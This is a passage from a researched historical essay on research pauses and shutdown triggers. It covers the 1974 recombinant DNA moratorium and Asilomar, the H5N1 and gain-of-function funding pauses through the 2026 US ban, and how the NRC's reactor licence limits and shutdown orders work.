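In May 1974, two months before the letter, the *New York Times* reported on the frog experiment and the prospect of using bacteria to make insulin. Niels Reimers, who ran technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached Berg and Cohen about a patent. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the profits from their research to private companies. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure on 24 June, and Stanford applied for a patent in November, four months into the moratorium.

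Stanford's patent application did not break the signatories' pledge, because it covered experiments that Cohen and Boyer had already done, and the signatories had pledged only to defer certain new ones. But it showed that competition to own the results could continue during a pause in experiments. While laboratories waited, Stanford was seeking rights to the basic method of cloning genes.

In February 1975, two weeks before the international meeting, Reimers told a Stanford administrator that biochemists there were worried about how other scientists would see the university's motives. The university was applying for a patent while its own scientists were advising everyone to "go slow". Stanford's lawyer assured them that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally, and Cohen said the university had taken the initiative. Yi cites the historian Matthew Cobb's view that Berg feared publicity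 about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Most of the scientists at the meeting did not know about the patent application.

Two of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors, Morrow and Robert Helling, refused to sign statements that they were not inventors. Morrow asked how anyone could patent methods developed mainly with NIH money. Stanford maintained that a patent would help with safety, and Cohen later said it would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. In August 1974, however, Reimers had conceded to the NIH that the main safeguard was scientists' responsible conduct, not patent rights.

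### Ending the halt at Asilomar

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg chose the final guest list himself. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and of the genetic engineering of people, so that participants could concentrate on laboratory accidents.

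Science for the People, an activist group whose members included several prominent biologists, sent an open letter urging the meeting to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. On the second day, Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he had helped start it.

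Little had changed in what anyone knew about the hazards. The working group on animal DNA was well aware of how little it knew, and that the answers would have to come from the experiments in question. The participants therefore relied mainly on the letter's other condition, ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, argued for "biological containment", which meant using bacteria, plasmids and phages too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of phage specialists worked overnight and had a design on paper by morning, but the safest tools were still mostly plans when the participants voted.

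On the last morning, Brenner suggested testing opinion on the proposition that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". It passed overwhelmingly. The organisers' full statement also passed, with four or five votes against. Two of those votes came from Watson and Cohen, who had signed the original letter, but neither was trying to prolong the halt. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement whose wording he had not seen.

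The scientists whose work the moratorium had stopped thus decided when to end it, but they attached conditions to resuming. The organisers set these out in the final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published that June. There were four tiers of risk, each with its own level of containment, and the participants agreed that some experiments should not go ahead at all. The new rules also applied to animal DNA, which the signatories had earlier left to each scientist's judgment. Scientists who cloned animal genes could therefore face tighter restrictions after the moratorium than during it.

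The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The full NIH guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 required only standard microbiological practice. P3 required negative air pressure, so that air would flow into the laboratory, not out, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving.

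The guidelines also assigned a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 required K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a weakened version of K-12, with only about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers had to confirm that weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

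The NIH guidelines were conditions of funding, not laws, so the NIH could punish a university by withholding money but had no such power over a private company. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, writes that the Asilomar agreements were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978.

### The insulin breach of 1977

Researchers at UCSF broke the guidelines within a year. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory, was competing with several other groups to clone the rat gene for insulin. From January to early March 1977 he used a plasmid from Boyer's laboratory called pBR322. He thought it had approval, but the NIH had not yet certified it.

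Yi reports that UCSF scientists discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones and showed that one of them contained insulin sequences. They eventually destroyed the successful clones. The group then published an insulin paper that described using a different, certified plasmid. Some people suspected that the experiment had not happened as described, because the group had finished it only three weeks after the NIH certified that plasmid.

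The breach came two years after the moratorium ended, so it isn't evidence that the moratorium failed, though people sometimes present it that way. It shows that compliance weakened once there was a prize to win. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory then wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Boyer found a legal way around the guidelines. He had founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976 and wanted to make human insulin. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, but the guidelines were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA and did not apply to a gene that chemists had built from scratch. Boyer commissioned an artificial insulin gene, and Genentech's scientists had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978. One of the chemists later said that the recombinant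 DNA controversy had influenced the choice to use an artificial gene.

### Why scientists complied

The moratorium lasted a little over seven months, and everyone knew from the start that scientists would reconsider it at a meeting early in 1975. It's much easier to give up an experiment until February than indefinitely. Even so, Watson already regretted signing the letter before the meeting began, and called himself a "jackass" for it.

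The signatories also controlled much of what other scientists needed to try the technique. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid that made the first cloning experiments possible. Other scientists often had to ask a signatory for help, as Berg's telephone calls show. This control would not have lasted, because the EcoRI method had, in Berg's words, "made it possible for anybody to do anything". A moratorium of several years would have had to restrain far more laboratories.

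Peer pressure must have helped. Nathans and Baltimore previewed the recommendations at meetings in Belgium and New York in May and June 1974, so many of the technique's most likely users heard about the halt from respected colleagues before they read about it. After the New York meeting, twelve members of the European Molecular Biology Organization, who were potential users themselves, wrote to its secretary general. They asked for safety recommendations and special laboratories so that they could work safely under restrictions rather than avoid them.

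Funders and scientific bodies supported the halt too. The National Academy of Sciences sponsored the letter, and Britain set up an expert committee within days of publication. The NIH funded most recombinant DNA projects, so a US scientist who openly defied the letter would have had reason to worry about their next grant. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, since the NIH seems never to have had to threaten anyone over the moratorium.

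Berg thought the scientists had complied at "considerable cost to their own scientific interests". He doubted that a similar meeting would work as well on the disputes of 2004, which often involved economic self-interest and deep ethical conflict. He was right that little money was at stake in 1974 compared with a few years later, but Stanford was applying for its patent, and Boyer was already thinking about making hormones such as insulin in bacteria.

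The moratorium's narrow scope probably explains the signatories' willingness to sign better than the lack of money does. The most valuable prospect in 1974 was to put useful animal or human genes into bacteria and harvest the product, and the signatories asked people only to think carefully before doing that. If the moratorium had covered all work with animal DNA, Cohen, Boyer and Hogness would have had much more to lose, though they might still have signed.

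### Historians' objections

Distillations describes the moratorium as a show of allegiance unmatched in the 50 years since, although influenza researchers also declared a voluntary halt to some bird-flu experiments in 2012. Historians have become more critical of such praise. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls Asilomar's reputation "near-mythic" and argues that its real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any particular rule. The objection is strong because the same small community declared the halt, defined the risks and decided when to resume. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke at Asilomar, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, which was a decision for society.

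Berg replied to some of these criticisms in 2004. He wrote that many of the ethical questions were still remote in 1975, and that the participants had to deal first with the hazard they had raised themselves. He also believed that the public trusted the scientists because they had come forward before anyone accused them. This is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but it does not address the complaint about who got to decide.

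A second dispute is about whether this caution slowed the field. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, studies the Boston area, where Cambridge, Massachusetts, turned the NIH guidelines into local law after a long public fight. He argues that the debates and local rules made it possible for a commercial biotechnology industry to operate there and did not hinder research. If so, restraint did the field little long-run harm and may even have helped it.

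The moratorium affected some researchers more than others. Yi calls its intention laudable but argues that it failed to deal with emerging commercial motives and demanded sacrifices from some of the field's pioneers. Mertz worked out the easy way to join DNA but declined to use it for cloning. She left recombinant DNA research, and neither she nor Morrow was legally recognized as an inventor on the patents, which named Cohen and Boyer. Berg lost the race to clone a gene, but he won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

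## Whom did the 2014–2017 gain-of-function funding pause stop?

Bird-flu researchers halted some of their own experiments in January 2012, nearly three years before the US government stopped paying for such work. They were studying H5N1, an influenza virus that circulates in poultry. It rarely makes people sick, but more than half of those known to have fallen ill have died. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The NIH had paid for both studies.

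In December 2011, before either team had published, the government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details that someone might misuse. It acted on the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel. Other critics worried more that an altered virus would accidentally escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

### The scientists' own moratorium

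On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that they agreed to stop any research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and any experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. All other H5N1 work could continue. The researchers did not promise to withhold the two papers that had caused the alarm, and the journals printed both in full by June, after the NSABB reversed its advice.

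The signatories had partly selfish reasons for stopping, since a short voluntary halt was better for them than a long imposed one. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues worried the government would move to stop the research, and said it was "a pity that it has come to this". Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, said researchers were also concerned about an open-ended moratorium. Stopping still meant putting off follow-up experiments that both team leaders were eager to do.

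The 60-day moratorium lasted a year because the researchers accepted a new condition for restarting. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva recommended continuing the moratorium until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety conditions for further work. Its end now depended on governments, which moved at different speeds. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, reported that a Dutch commission had found Fouchier's existing precautions adequate, while Canada required its highest level of containment and the United States was still deliberating. They thought it unreasonable to wait until every country had decided.

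On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the moratorium over. They said its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Fouchier planned to restart within weeks with non-NIH funding. Kawaoka had to wait because he relied on US funding and the government had not finished its guidelines.

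Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. *Nature* agreed in an editorial that such an assessment was still lacking. Fouchier took the signatories' unanimity as evidence for restarting, saying in NPR's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research* (2013) that 40 of the world's leading influenza experts seemed to think the benefits outweighed the risks. The same 40 had agreed to stop, and many of them wanted to resume their experiments, so their judgment could hardly settle the matter. But they had kept to the moratorium for six times as long as they first promised, which is good evidence that it bound its signatories.

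### What the government stopped paying for

The government's own pause followed several accidents in federal laboratories, none connected with the ferret experiments. In June 2014, as many as 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were exposed to anthrax. A few weeks later, Food and Drug Administration staff found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. These accidents gave officials reason to doubt that any laboratory could reliably contain a virus designed to spread.

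On 17 October 2014 the White House and the health department announced a pause in new funding for certain gain-of-function research on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The government would not release new money for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). Researchers could still test natural strains unless they expected the tests to make the virus more harmful or transmissible. They could also study isolated genes or build computer models.

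The effect on work already under way depended on how the government funded it. In a Q&A that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that it had stopped contract-funded work, while grant-funded work was "subject to a voluntary pause". In the October announcement, officials had also encouraged researchers with no federal money to pause voluntarily. Grant-holders had less choice than "voluntary" suggests, because NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out "new or continuation funding" for affected work. A researcher who declined to pause could therefore carry on only until the current instalment ran out.

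The head of a funding agency could also exempt research from the pause by determining in writing that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The pause would end when the federal government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. Officials hoped to complete the policy in less than a year, but it took three years and two months.

### Eighteen projects and seven exemptions

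The NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the scientists in charge. At an NSABB meeting on 25 November 2014, a White House official said these were the only federally funded projects he knew of that the pause might affect.

One of the scientists was Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, who was altering the MERS virus to produce a version that would make mice as sick as it makes people. MERS does not make ordinary mice ill, so researchers could not easily use them to test vaccines and drugs against it. Baric told NPR, in *How tilt toward safety stopped scientists virus research*, that he was probably making the virus more dangerous "if you're a mouse". The pause applied to his work because officials had written the rule to cover all mammals.

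In December 2014 the NIH let seven studies resume after two months on hold, five on a mouse model for MERS and two on influenza, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) gives the same totals, 18 projects affected and seven exempted, so at most eleven stayed on hold longer. The number may have been lower, because the NIH was still discussing individual experiments with the researchers and had warned that the count could change.

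Fouchier was among the researchers whose work remained on hold. He received stop-work orders in October 2014 and told NPR (*NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned*, 2014) that he had not applied for a waiver. Instead, he asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly so that he could continue the rest. When the pause ended in December 2017, he told WNYC (*NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse*) that his NIH-funded research had been on hold "for several years now".

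Eleven projects is a tiny share of American biomedical research, but the pause was a serious matter for the laboratories involved. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, made this point at the November meeting. Most of the NSABB's members worried more that the pause covered too much research than too little. They voted 20 to 1 for a statement urging the government to clarify the pause's scope and create a quick route to exemptions.

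### Who decided whether a project was covered

According to the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), a decision about the pause at the NIH began with the program officer who managed the grant or contract. It then went to an internal committee, to the office of the institute director, Anthony Fauci, and to the NIH director, who made the final decision. The NIH also asked researchers to assess whether the pause applied to their own experiments. Everyone involved either did the research or worked for the agency that funded it.

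Federal agencies, where the accidents had happened, decided for themselves whether the pause covered their work, and neither the CDC nor the US Department of Agriculture reported any that it had to stop. Michael Shaw of the CDC told the meeting that an internal board had reviewed the agency's projects, which he described as work on vaccines and on resistance to antiviral drugs, and found that none fell under the pause. A representative of the Department of Agriculture said that its bird-flu projects were not covered either, because its scientists studied the viruses in poultry and did not usually put them into mammals. Both explanations fit the wording of the pause. But Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, doubted whether the CDC had applied the right test, and asked whether it was doing anything like its earlier reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Shaw replied that the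 CDC had ended those experiments and planned no others like them.

The best-documented decision concerns the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit with a five-year NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses. It passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Internal emails about the decision became public through a lawsuit by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research. The group's article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* quotes the emails at length, and these quotations are more useful than the group's descriptions. The viruses in these experiments were too genetically different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, so the episode does not settle where the pandemic came from.

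In May 2016 EcoHealth reported that its Chinese partners had built two chimeras, viruses made by combining parts of different viruses. They had taken the genes for the spike, the protein a coronavirus uses to enter a cell, from two newly discovered bat viruses and put them into a third, called WIV1. They did this in September 2015 without first telling the NIH. EcoHealth now proposed to test the chimeras in cells and in mice with some human genes, and to make similar chimeras from MERS.

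Erik Stemmy, the program officer, and Jenny Greer, who handled the grant's finances and terms, asked whether the pause applied. Peter Daszak, then EcoHealth's president, answered on 8 June. He argued that the new viruses were "SARS-like" rather than SARS, that nobody had shown WIV1 to infect people, and that an earlier study by Baric's group suggested the chimeras would not be more harmful. He did not mention that the same group had concluded a few months before that viruses of the WIV1 type could infect people directly. He promised to stop all the experiments and notify the NIH if any chimera proved more pathogenic.

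On 30 June, Stemmy passed these assurances to more than a dozen colleagues and asked whether they had any concerns. Linda Lambert, who ran the respiratory diseases branch, replied that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the MERS experiments had more potential for gain of function, but she wrote that Daszak had "all the right stoppages in place". Several others replied that they had no concerns. On 7 July, Greer told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply, on condition that the researchers stop at once and notify the NIH institute and the Wuhan laboratory's biosafety committee if a virus showed tenfold growth.

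After the letter was sent, one official, Irene Glowinski, was still asking whether anyone had to approve the Wuhan laboratory for work at biosafety level 3, the second-highest containment level. Officials then discussed whether a single SARS gene would bring the work under stricter federal rules. A senior colleague thought a single gene "should be OK", and nobody checked with the CDC.

The NIH says the grant met the criteria of neither the pause nor the policy that followed. Fauci and Daszak both told Congress that the experiments were not the kind the pause restricted. Ebright calls Lambert's reading a "deliberate misrepresentation", since the pause named "SARS viruses" in the plural. His charge seems too strong, because the government had not said how closely a bat virus must resemble SARS to count, and the test was what someone could reasonably anticipate beforehand, not what happened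 later. The NIH's process for predicting the results was the weaker part of its decision, because officials relied heavily on predictions from the grantee, who wanted the money, and settled the question by email in about a week.

The condition in Greer's letter was a small-scale pause trigger, and it failed. It set a numerical limit and required the researchers to stop and report if they reached it, but the NIH depended on them to say when they had. EcoHealth later reported that one chimera had been far more infectious than WIV1 in the mice with human genes, at times exceeding the NIH's limit. In 2024 the health department suspended the grant, citing EcoHealth's poor oversight of the Wuhan experiments and its failure to stop them and report this result immediately. The department has since barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

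### From a pause to case-by-case review

The White House issued guidance for a replacement policy in January 2017. The health department adopted its version, "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO), that December. The funding pause ended on 19 December with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

Under P3CO, a proposal first had to pass the NIH's ordinary scientific review. Officials then asked whether the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that was likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. If so, they sent the proposal to a health department committee of specialists from several fields. The committee considered, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the researchers could do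 the work safely. It could find a project acceptable or unacceptable, or ask for changes to the experiments or the precautions. The funding agency made the final decision and reported it to the department and the White House.

The committee reviewed only four projects. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, gives their fates:

| Referred | Project | Outcome |
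|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu becomes transmissible through the air | Accepted with changes; NIH institute released the funds in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird-flu viruses in mammals | Accepted with changes; NIH institute released the funds in 2019 |
| 2019 | Part of an influenza research centre's programme | Enhanced-pathogen work refused; other work funded |
| 2024 | Undisclosed | Enhanced-pathogen work refused; no part funded |

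Both of the 2018 projects had been subject to the 2014 pause, so their gain-of-function experiments went without funding for more than four years. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2022 that the committee had approved the third project with extra precautions, but ASPR later said the committee had found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. On either account, that work did not go ahead.

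Critics see the low count as a sign that P3CO caught too little. The count is hard to interpret because the committee saw only what the NIH sent it, and researchers may have withdrawn or redesigned proposals to avoid review. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on withdrawals. It also found that the health department appeared to be the only federal agency to have set up a review under the 2017 guidance.

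Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers, wants independent oversight and public transparency, and thinks the EcoHealth emails show why past policies failed. Officials have replied in part. ASPR says it keeps proposals private when the government does not fund them. Jeffery Taubenberger, the acting director of Fauci's former institute, argued in 2025 that deciding what counts as gain-of-function "is not a simple black-and-white issue", and that well-informed people could disagree wherever officials drew the line. He is right that the line is hard to draw, but that strengthens the case for publishing the reasons for these decisions. Under ASPR's rule, outsiders learn least about the proposals that the committee considered too dangerous, even though those would best show where the line is.

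### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 ban

In 2024 the U.S. government published a broader policy that divided risky biological research into two categories. The *US DURC PEPP Implementation Guidance* provided for department-level review of the second category, which covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

President Trump ordered a replacement policy in May 2025 and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page, the NIH announced the next month that it would terminate such projects if foreign institutions were conducting them in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all the others. The new pause applied to any infectious agent or toxin that researchers might make more harmful or more transmissible, whereas the 2014 pause had applied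 to three kinds of virus.

Tuberculosis researchers were affected most. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and noted that an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards on various subjects for possible suspension. Critics doubt that the tuberculosis studies could start a pandemic, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

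The president had given officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they finished it on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced both P3CO and the 2024 policy and went further than either, with an outright ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

The ban covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that is intended to achieve, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An agency can still fund a project that only might produce such an outcome if a new independent board has reviewed it and advised that the ban doesn't apply. The board must name its members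 and report on its recommendations every year, which partly addresses the complaint about secrecy.

The policy also includes a pause trigger for researchers. A scientist whose federally funded work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop the work immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. EcoHealth had accepted a similar duty in 2016, but the penalties are now explicit. An institution or researcher who breaks the rules may lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The board may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern. Such audits are better than waiting for a grantee's progress report, but an auditor might not learn from a declaration what happened in the laboratory.

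Officials closed one gap from 2014 by expressly applying the rules to agencies that conduct research as well as those that fund it. Another gap remains largely open because researchers using only private money may still do the banned experiments, although institutions with federal life-science funding must report them each year. The government says it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work.

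Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer says the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

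Work suspended in 2025 did not resume when the policy appeared. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until it had issued its own requirements and the review board existed. Officials had 90 days, until 18 October, to establish the board. In early December, ASPR still listed no reviews under the new policy on its page and promised further details of the board "at a later date".

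### Was the funder bound?

The government's own 2014 pause kept the NIH from funding much gain-of-function research for three years, even though the agency's leaders had publicly defended the research as useful. The agency lost some results it might have wanted, but it kept the money. In the two projects that later went through P3CO, it redirected the funds within the same awards to other research. The scientists, however, lost the experiments they had planned their work around. Officials could also exempt a project whenever they judged the need urgent, as they did for seven of the 18 projects.

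The pause placed only loose limits on the NIH as a funder and did not restrict the government's own laboratories. It stopped outside researchers, but not through a commitment of their own, since they neither wrote it nor decided when it would end.

The delays in 2014 and 2025 fit this pattern. Both times the government made restarting depend on a policy it had not finished, set itself a deadline and missed it by many months, while other people's experiments waited. Those who order a halt have little reason to end it quickly if it doesn't hold up their own work. That is partly an advantage for anyone worried about the experiments. Fouchier and his colleagues lifted their own moratorium after a year, over the objections of critics who wanted an independent assessment first. He could not lift the NIH's pause, but the NIH could withhold only its own money, so he could look for funding elsewhere.

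## How do nuclear shutdown rules work, and when are they not applied?

Unlike the NIH, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can forbid the activity itself, because every commercial reactor in the United States needs an NRC licence, which the agency can suspend or revoke. Its orders show how a legally enforceable pause trigger works and how such a trigger can still fail to stop anything. Because the NRC halts other organisations' work, and those organisations bear the cost, its orders can't show whether an organisation will halt itself.

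### Limits in the licence

Every reactor licence includes operating limits called technical specifications. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the company applying for the licence proposes limits based on its analysis of how the plant would behave in an accident, and the NRC may add others. In an example from the NRC, the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch in the reactor's cooling system. That figure becomes the limit, and it is part of the licence once the NRC approves it.

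Some of the specifications are safety limits on quantities, such as pressure, that could damage the barriers holding in radioactive material. According to David Lochbaum's *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (2013), an operator that exceeds one must shut the reactor down and needs formal NRC authorisation to restart it. Lochbaum worked in the nuclear industry for nearly 20 years before joining the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation.

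The pause triggers in a nuclear plant's licence are called limiting conditions for operation. The regulations, published online in the government's eCFR, set them at the lowest level of equipment performance required for safe operation.

These conditions usually apply well before anyone is in danger, because reactors have backup components. In a 1980 letter to operators, the NRC explained that the conditions generally require every redundant component of a safety system to work. A plant with two emergency pumps, for example, may need only one in an accident. If one breaks, the reactor is still protected, but the operator has to act because losing the other would leave it with no pump.

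Suppose the licence lets such a plant run for 72 hours with one pump out of service. A test at noon on Monday shows that a pump has failed, so the operator has until noon on Thursday to repair it. At noon on Tuesday the second pump fails as well. The licence doesn't cover running without either pump, so a general shutdown clause applies. In the NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation* for one plant, that clause allows eight hours to reach hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still hot, and another 30 hours to reach cold shutdown. The operator must stop the chain reaction by 8 p.m. on Tuesday and cool the reactor down by 2 a.m. on Thursday. If it repairs one pump on Wednesday, it can call off the shutdown, but it must still fix the other by noon on Thursday, because the 72 hours run from the discovery of the first failure. Another plant's *Limiting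 Conditions for Operation* require the operator to start towards hot shutdown immediately and then allow 36 hours to reach cold shutdown.

Once the operator has found a fault, it has little left to decide. But the time limit doesn't start until someone finds the fault, and that is usually the operator's job. According to Lochbaum (2006), in *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, NRC inspectors audit only about 5 percent of a plant's activities. He reports that within weeks of the NRC putting Crystal River 3 in Florida on a list of troubled plants in January 1997, the plant's staff found dozens of safety problems, including that neither emergency feedwater pump would work as needed in an accident. Most of the problems dated from the plant's start-up 20 years earlier, and many tests and inspections had missed them.

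### Orders to shut down

The NRC can also stop a reactor for reasons not listed in its licence. It may change, suspend or revoke a licence by order if public health, safety or the public interest requires. The owner can contest the order, and anyone else it would harm normally has 20 days to request a hearing. Under the rules in the eCFR, the NRC can make the order effective immediately if safety demands it or the owner broke the rules wilfully, so a reactor ordered to shut down stays off while the order is contested. Some orders formalise an agreement. NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists one from 2016 that made binding what the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan had agreed to in mediation.

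In March 1979 the NRC ordered five plants to shut down over calculations of the stress on their pipes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) names Beaver Valley, Maine Yankee and Surry among the plants the NRC has ordered shut because of poor protection against earthquakes. The 1979 shutdowns probably lasted weeks or months, since Lochbaum's list of outages of a year or more includes none that began that March. One of Surry's two reactors was already out of service for major repairs and stayed out until August 1980.

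Later that month, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Unit 1 had been out of service since 17 February and was undamaged, but the NRC ordered it to stay shut. It did not run again until 9 October 1985, more than six and a half years after it had stopped.

The NRC shut down both reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, on 31 March 1987, after discovering that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The agency no longer trusted the people running the plant, even though no equipment had failed. One reactor restarted in May 1989 and the other that December.

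According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, Peach Bottom was the only operating plant the NRC had shut down with an enforcement order in the agency's 28-year history. This seems to conflict with the shutdown orders of March 1979, which dealt with a technical problem common to several plants, but GAO may have counted only orders that punished an owner's misconduct. Either way, the NRC has seldom used this power against a running reactor.

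### How the longest shutdowns began

Lochbaum found that between 1966 and 2006, 41 reactors had a total of 51 outages lasting at least a year. Four followed serious damage, such as a fire, and 11 were for replacing or repairing a major component. In the other 36, so many faults had built up that the owner needed more than a year to make the plant fit to run. The Union of Concerned Scientists later added a 52nd, at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. The group's *No More Fukushimas; No More Fort Calhouns* describes how that outage, planned for six to eight weeks, lasted two and a half years.

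Lochbaum's dates and case histories allow a rough count of who decided to stop each reactor, though he did not record this directly. Only two of the 51 outages, both at Peach Bottom, clearly began with an NRC shutdown order. In at least two more, at Three Mile Island 1 and San Onofre 1 in California, the reactor was already off when the NRC ordered it to stay off. There may be others, since he gives detailed histories of only a few cases. But if GAO's count is roughly right, owners began nearly all of the outages themselves, because of an accident, a worn-out part, a planned refuelling or a problem they could no longer put off.

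Owners were often not entirely free in deciding to shut down their reactors. In 1985, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, faced an NRC audit of whether safety equipment at its Sequoyah plant could survive accident conditions, and it hired consultants to check first. Their findings were so bad that the TVA voluntarily shut down both reactors that August. It then tried to limit repairs to that equipment, but the NRC insisted on wider changes. When the TVA declined to have an independent firm check its work, the NRC sent its own inspectors, who found more than 60 problems in a single system. One reactor was out for 2.7 years and the other for 3.2.

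The NRC's strongest leverage over an owner is therefore often its control over restarting. When GAO wrote its report, the maximum fine was $120,000 per violation per day. By comparison, Lochbaum estimates that the 51 outages cost nearly $82 billion in lost revenue over almost 135 reactor-years, or about $1.7 million a day for each reactor. Revenue isn't profit, but an owner facing only a fine would often do better to pay it and keep running.

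| Reactor | Out of service | Main problem | How the halt began | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 1 | February 1979 to October 1985 | Accident at the neighbouring reactor | Already off | Ordered it to stay off |
| San Onofre 1 | February 1982 to November 1984 | Weak protection against earthquakes | Scheduled refuelling | Ordered an upgrade before restart, then allowed restart without it |
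| Sequoyah 1 and 2 | August 1985 to 1988 | Equipment that might fail in an accident | Owner's decision | Insisted on wider repairs |
| Peach Bottom 2 and 3 | March 1987 to 1989 | Staff asleep on duty | NRC order | Ordered the shutdown |
| Davis-Besse | February 2002 to March 2004 | Cracked nozzles, then corrosion | Date agreed with the NRC | Drafted an order but did not issue it; later controlled the restart |

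### When the NRC lets a reactor run

The NRC can formally relax a licence condition by issuing a notice of enforcement discretion, in which it tells an operator that it won't enforce that condition for a short, stated time. An operator might ask for one if a repair will take 76 hours and its licence allows 72. Shutting down a reactor puts some strain on the plant, so forcing a shutdown over four hours could add more risk than it removes. The NRC has to approve the request, so an operator can't exempt itself.

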